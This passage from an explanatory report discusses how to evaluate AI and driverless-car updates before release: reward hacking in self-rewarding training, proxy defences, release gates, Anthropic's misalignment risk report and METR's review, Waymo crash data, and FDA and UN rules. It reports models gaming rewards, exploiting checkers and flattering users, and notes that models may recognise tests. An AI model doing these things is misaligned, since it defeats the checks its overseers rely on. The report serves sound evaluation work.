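The two scores therefore diverge when errors have something in common. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) uses this idea to explain why He and colleagues saw stable training with up to 128 problems and reward hacking with 512 or more. The model learns about each problem only from that problem, but all the problems strengthen a general habit, such as preferring a certain number. With more problems, the model takes longer to settle on an answer to each, so the habit has more time to take over. In a small network, removing the shared habit prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. But Ding's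 advance predictions of which runs would collapse were no more accurate than predicting that every run would collapse.

Whether and when training collapses also depends on the starting model. In He and colleagues' tests, one base model collapsed by step 40 and another by step 200, while a further-trained model related to the second remained stable throughout. A developer therefore can't assume that a number of training steps that was safe for one system will be safe for another.

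### How well the defences work

A system cannot directly exploit a measure that plays no part in its training. Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small labelled validation set to stop training near peak performance, which works well for a sudden collapse but would miss a slow decline of a point or two. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a private benchmark built from real coding sessions by Cursor's engineers, with separate tests for faults such as editing code when the user has only asked a question. The protection weakens if developers repeatedly use the same private score to choose between versions, because they then also favour versions that benefit from the score's errors. It also depends on someone anticipating the fault, and nobody anticipated sycophancy in OpenAI's release tests.

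Independent judges help only if they make different mistakes. Adding votes from the same model doesn't ensure this, as *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40% of the time, a majority of five answers is wrong in 68% of cases and a majority of 101 in about 98%. *Co-rewarding* (2025) instead compares the model's answers to a question with its answers to a rephrased version. Its voting accuracy stayed stable where that of ordinary majority voting fell sharply, but a model that gave the same wrong answer to both versions would still be rewarded.

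Checks that are easier than the task are more promising. He and colleagues had models build sums that reach a target number and then check their own results. The reward became less accurate around step 200, as the model started to exploit the checker, but its accuracy recovered and true performance kept rising. However, one base model learned successfully with only one of two wordings of the checking instructions.

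Fresh expert audits can correct a proxy as the system changes. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same amount of reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, each with a new reward model trained on new feedback, would raise the final gold score by β*d* log *k*. Going from one round to two would raise the score as much as going from two to four. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and the researchers did not test it. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), removing the wrong majority labels was enough to stabilise training, so a few expert labels could help a lot if they covered the cases where the majority is wrong.

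Auditors should look especially at the answers that earned a reward. In an experiment described in *TRUER* (2026), the majority-vote reward was correct for 94.67% of answers early in training and 94.21% at the end, but 82% of the remaining errors were rewards for wrong answers. The reward's overall accuracy stayed high partly because wrong answers outside the majority correctly earned nothing.

Side effects are easy to count and need no labels. A developer can track how often the system edits, asks questions or makes broken calls, how long its answers are, and how often different problems get the same answer. Which side effects to count depends on the reward. A study by He and colleagues found that rewarding the probability of a whole answer led to overly short answers, while rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition. Cursor noticed Composer 2 leaving long reasoning in code comments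 and using only the terminal, and adds rewards to discourage such habits. Once a count is part of the reward, the system is trained to optimize it, so the developer needs another way to check for the problem. Counts also cover only known faults, but a broader audit can find unfamiliar ones, as OpenAI's did with calculator hacking.

People can object to a fault before anyone has defined it. After the GPT-4o release, OpenAI committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. The evidence for this policy is largely one failure seen in hindsight, and OpenAI does not report how often its testers have objected to updates that turned out well. A vague objection can still prompt a specific test. For example, if testers say that a model feels off, experts can compare the old and new versions' replies to people who want approval for a bad decision, without knowing which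 version wrote each reply.

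## Using the evidence to decide on deployment

A release gate is a rule, set in advance, for the results a version must achieve before it goes to users. Without one, a team tends to decide which results matter after seeing them. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts because the A/B test looked good, and the company had no rule for how much weight to give those doubts.

### Building a release gate

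A deployment gate starts with a claim that evidence could prove false, such as "Version 8 answers a larger share of this month's customer requests correctly than version 7." This claim specifies the requests, the versions being compared and the result that matters, whereas "Version 8 is better" is too vague to test. The team then sets the smallest gain that would justify a release. Every release takes work and may introduce unknown faults, so a gain of a tenth of a percentage point may not be enough.

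For each harm that must not increase, the team sets a margin and requires the unfavourable end of the confidence interval to stay within it. The Swedish mammography trial applied this rule with a margin of a 20% rise in interval cancers. Requiring only "no significant increase" is much weaker, because an increase would hardly ever be statistically significant in a test with 20 cases.

A few hundred expert labels can be enough to show that accuracy has improved, but they provide almost no information about rare failures, so each part of the deployment gate needs its own evidence. A simulator or an uncorrected judge model can help the team choose which versions to evaluate with expert labels, but the team should not rely on either to decide whether to deploy unless it has correctly predicted the effects of similar updates.

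The team also has to choose what to compare the new version with. The National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023) summarises a 2022 workshop for the US Air Force at which participants could not settle what counts as "good enough". Dave Coppler, a military tester, said a wing he had served with compared new systems with what it already had. Thomas Longstaff of the Software Engineering Institute worried that testing strictly to written requirements could lead the Air Force to discard systems with surprisingly better results.

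Finally, the gate includes rules for what triggers withdrawal, who decides and how fast. The old version has to remain ready to run. For a system that keeps notes, this includes a copy of the old notes, because nobody has tested the old software with the new version's notes.

### A wrong release against a wrong delay

Let *p* be the probability that the new version is worse than the old one. Let *B* be the total benefit if it is better and *H* the total harm if it is worse, both over the time it would stay in use. Releasing it is worthwhile on average if

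$$(1-p)\,B > p\,H, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p < \frac{B}{B+H}$$

If the harm would be nine times the benefit, the team should release only when *p* is below 10%. Fast detection and withdrawal reduce *H*, so a team can accept more doubt about a fault it would notice and reverse within a day. It can accept very little doubt about a fault that kills people or stays hidden for years.

Delay can also do harm. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study that modelled the introduction of self-driving cars and found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Waymo has a financial interest in that conclusion, which holds only if the cars really are safer. The argument is also weaker for an update, because a company that holds back a new version still has the old one on the road, and the delay forgoes only the difference in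 safety between them.

The same quantities limit how much more evidence is worth buying. Suppose *B* is £40,000, *H* is £200,000 and *p* is 10%. Releasing now gains £16,000 on average (£36,000 minus £20,000). Perfect knowledge would only avoid the £20,000 expected loss, so buying more than 400 labels at £50 each can't pay off. A real sample is worth less because it leaves some doubt.

This limit falls quickly as updates become more frequent. A version that lasts five hours has little time to do good or harm, so few labels are worth buying for it alone. But later versions may inherit its faults, and then the harm lasts much longer. Developers could group updates into fewer releases or audit the current version on a fixed schedule.

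### Safety arguments and shared flaws

For systems that can injure people, developers often write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe. It starts from a main claim, such as "this car poses no unreasonable risk on these roads", divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model* covers one of the smaller claims, that a trained model meets its safety requirements. It calls for evidence from every defined operating scenario, with test data not used in training. It also notes that the assumptions about the surroundings are hard to verify.

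This structure lets a reviewer trace which claims depend on others. For example, the claim that an update handles sudden lane changes safely may depend on a simulation, and the simulation's validity on the claim that simulated drivers brake like real ones. If real drivers brake later, the reviewer knows to doubt the safety claim and any other conclusion that depends on the simulated braking.

It also shows when several pieces of evidence share a weakness. Suppose one update in ten is harmful, and each of three tests passes 90% of good updates and 20% of harmful ones. If the tests make their mistakes independently, an update that passes all three has about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If all three use the same judge model and always reach the same verdict, the chance is 2.4%, the same as after one test.

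Safeguards can share flaws too. In Waymo's cars, a separate AI-based layer checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law, according to Waymo. Say the main system plans a dangerous path once in 10,000 trips and the layer misses one dangerous path in 1,000. If these failures were independent, a dangerous path would get through once in 10 million trips. But if one dangerous path in 50 involves an object that none of the car's sensors can pick up, both systems fail together at least once in 500,000 trips. (These numbers are invented.)

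### A conclusion that reviewers accepted on inadequate evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) applies this kind of argument to the company's own AI models. One part covers misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In it, Anthropic claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It supports the second claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour.

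One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, the behaviour tests, the good record of earlier models and the tests for hidden capabilities all become less convincing for the same reason.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low in July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk.

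That last doubt is the most serious for a release decision, because a test that gives the same result whether the risk is high or low is no evidence for either. The reviewers' own reason depends on the current model's limited ability, so it would not apply to a more capable successor. Their review was also fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and they kept all their conclusions.

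METR has made similar findings about a different risk, that AI could automate research and development. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In November, after the company had shared extensive private data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which is useful only if the company can tell when a model crosses it.

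Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that auditing is premature until companies make structured, standardised claims that outsiders can verify or refute. Anthropic's numbered claims have some of that structure. But when a claim contains a phrase such as "somewhat unlikely", an auditor can't tell which result would prove it wrong.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

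If a car has a failure rate of *p* per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without a failure is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

If a car fails at a rate of *p* per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is 5% when *np* is about 3. After *n* failure-free miles, an evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a car fails less than once per 100 million miles takes about 300 million failure-free miles. One failure raises the requirement to about 470 million miles, and two raise it to 630 million.

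Even a good car will often fail such a test. If its true failure rate is one per 200 million miles, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of driving 300 million miles without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the software stays the same and that the miles driven resemble future use. Waymo's fleet drove about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, or roughly 4 million a week. At that pace, 300 million miles would take almost a year and a half, and the software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

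### Waymo's road record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
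| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row is based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Even with so few crashes, chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Waymo's advantage was smallest in rear-end collisions, where it had 48% fewer crashes with injuries.

The human figures come from police records for passenger vehicles, leave out motorways and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. For crashes with any injury, Waymo also adjusts for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in these crashes would still be about 74%.

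Outside analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026). Waymo itself notes that its cities have no appreciable snow and that the comparison does not adjust for the time of day. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. A study with the reinsurance company Swiss Re compared Waymo with a stricter standard, human drivers in recent car models, and found 90% fewer injury claims against Waymo over 25 million miles.

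Sifakis, the computer scientist who rejects crash-free simulated miles as proof, complained more generally to 肖 that US manufacturers publish their own statistics without clear rules for how anyone should prove safety. Federal rules do require Waymo to report crashes, and the company publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. This addresses much of the worry about selective figures, but it doesn't meet his demand for proof that tests cover every kind of danger. The record also doesn't cover deaths as a separate category, because Waymo has too few miles for a meaningful comparison.

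### What earlier miles prove about a new version

Many software versions drove the 271.3 million miles. Waymo combines the miles because splitting them by version would leave too few crashes for each. The combined data are strong evidence that its service has been safer than human driving, but much weaker evidence about the next update. If an update doubled the rate of serious-injury crashes from 1.1 to 2.2 per 100 million miles, the chance of seeing no such crash in its first 20 million miles would fall only from 80% to 64%. Seeing none would therefore be only weak evidence that the rate hadn't doubled.

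Evidence from miles driven with the old version applies most convincingly to situations where the new version behaves exactly the same. Suppose an update changes the car's behaviour once per 1,000 miles, or 100,000 times in 100 million miles. To show that these changes would cause less than one serious crash in total, engineers need about 300,000 trials of such situations without one. A simulator can run that many if it represents the situations well, but encountering them on the road would take 300 million miles.

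The record is also evidence about the company's release process. Waymo tests each candidate against acceptance criteria and presents good results on the road as support for that procedure. But the rule of three applies to releases too. If none of twenty updates was harmful, the company can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 14% of such updates are harmful. Applying that limit to the next update assumes it is no more ambitious than the earlier ones.

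### Official rules for systems that change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Congress wrote this into law in December 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance for AI devices two years later. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, sets out the data, retraining methods, tests and pass marks for each, and assesses the risks. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can release a changed version without a new application, provided the version stays within the plan and passes its tests.

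The law also protects against gradual decline. Many manufacturers get clearance by showing that a new device is equivalent to an existing one. They must compare it with the version that the FDA cleared or approved, not with one changed later under a plan.

A UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicle systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It is not yet in force. The Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July, and countries have six months from the UN's notice to object (United Nations, 2026).

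UN News (2026) reports that the regulation requires an audited safety management system for the vehicle's whole life, and that manufacturers must show that their simulators and other test environments are credible. According to session records on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the drafts rely more on the safety case and on monitoring in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A changed version therefore doesn't have to complete a fixed number of miles, but the manufacturer must keep its safety argument valid. An older UN rule, Regulation 156, already requires manufacturers to assess whether a software update affects an approved system.

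The new regulation also requires better driving than the human average. Connected Automated Driving quotes the draft's standard as "a competent and careful human driver". Waymo's public crash comparison can't show that its system meets this standard, because the human drivers in the comparison include careless ones. Waymo does compare its system with a model of an attentive, sober driver in collision-avoidance tests, but it lacks the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for such drivers.

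China has issued a mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, which applies from 1 July 2027. A draft revision of its road traffic law would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations that occur while the system is driving. Sifakis told 肖 that China's approach of writing rules and testing compliance may slow the technology but will be an advantage in the long run. Compliance tests are limited for learning systems because a pass applies only to the version tested. Since January 2026, a separate standard, GB 44496-2024, has set requirements for software updates in new vehicle types.

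When a National Academies committee examined Air Force testing in 2023, the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and maintaining AI, and the Pentagon's operational test office had not published formal guidance. The committee also found no clear line between developmental and operational testing for AI, which makes it harder to tell when a changed version has passed. The test office issued a manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024.

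The committee wanted every substantive update to a mission-critical or safety-critical system to undergo an operational test before forces use it. The test could be small and run in a realistic simulation, and its extent should depend on how much has changed. Testers, developers and users would have to agree on how much testing is enough. This is more flexible than the FDA's approach, but it lets people argue about the standard after they have seen the new version.

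### A decision from start to finish

In an invented example, an AI assistant at an energy supplier reads customers' written requests and changes their accounts, 100,000 times a month. One customer in five is behind with payments. Version 8 has learned from staff corrections and may replace version 7. The supplier expects version 9 in two months.

The gate has three requirements, which the team wrote before testing:

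- Experts must find version 8 more accurate by at least 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval entirely above zero.
- For customers behind with payments, the interval must rule out a loss of more than 2 points. Otherwise, they stay with version 7.
- Version 8 must wrongly end a customer's contract in fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests, at 95% confidence.

Testing starts with simulated customers because they are cheap. Version 8 succeeds with 88% of them, compared with 82% for version 7. In nine earlier updates, the real gain was between 0 and 7 points smaller than the simulated one. Using Tan and Zrnic's method, this gives an 80% interval of −1 to +6 points for the real gain. This result is promising enough to justify paying for expert labels, but not any release of version 8.

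Experts then score both versions' answers to the same 600 recent requests. Next, the supplier gives each version to 4,000 randomly chosen customers and counts those who don't write again within two weeks. During this limited release, staff confirm every contract termination.

| | All customers | Up to date with payments | Behind with payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests scored by experts | 600 | 480 | 120 |
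| Errors fixed by version 8 | 42 | 37 | 5 |
| New errors in version 8 | 24 | 13 | 11 |
| Change in accuracy (95% interval) | +3.0 (0.4 to 5.6) | +5.0 (2.1 to 7.9) | −5.0 (−11.5 to 1.5) |
| Change in customers who don't write again (95% interval) | +0.6 (−1.1 to 2.3) | +1.5 (−0.4 to 3.4) | −3.0 (−7.3 to 1.3) |

The estimated gain is 6 points from the simulator, 3 from the experts, and almost none from the limited release. These estimates differ partly because the live test counts customers who write again rather than wrong answers. Suppose earlier audits showed that 60% of customers write again after a wrong answer and 10% after a right one. Only half of any gain in accuracy would then appear in the live figures. A true gain of 5 points among customers who are up to date would appear as 2.5 points, which is within the live test's interval.

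The results for customers behind with payments are more worrying. Neither the expert scores nor the repeat messages are conclusive, but they have different weaknesses and both suggest that performance got worse for this group. The simulator could not have revealed this because all its simulated customers paid on time. Version 8 meets the first requirement but not the second.

The team considers labelling another 400 requests from customers who are behind. At £10 each, this would cost £4,000 and narrow the interval to about 3 points either side. If version 8 turned out to be 2 points better for these customers after all, it would give 800 more correct answers over two months and 40,000 requests. At £5 each, those answers would be worth £4,000, which only matches the cost of the labels. Since such a gain now looks unlikely, the labels aren't worth buying. These customers keep version 7, and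 the developers study the 11 new errors.

The third requirement needs other evidence. Even if the limited release produced no wrongly ended contracts, its 4,000 requests would support only a rate below 7.5 in 10,000. So the team runs version 8 silently on 30,000 requests from customers who are up to date. Version 8 proposes ending the contract in 600 of them, and staff check these proposals and find no mistakes. This supports an error rate below 0.5% among such proposals, which corresponds to just under 1 in 10,000 requests. If staff had found one mistake, they would have needed to check about 950 proposals to support the same limit.

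The supplier releases version 8 to a quarter of the customers who are up to date, and then to nearly all of them. It keeps a random 5% on version 7 for comparison. If version 8 wrongly ends even one contract, the supplier stops automatic endings the same day. It returns to version 7 if a sequential test shows that customers on version 8 write again more often than those on version 7. For version 9, the team will need newly labelled requests, because the developers have seen the errors in the old ones. It will compare version 9 with version 8 for customers who are up to date and with version 7 for those who are behind.
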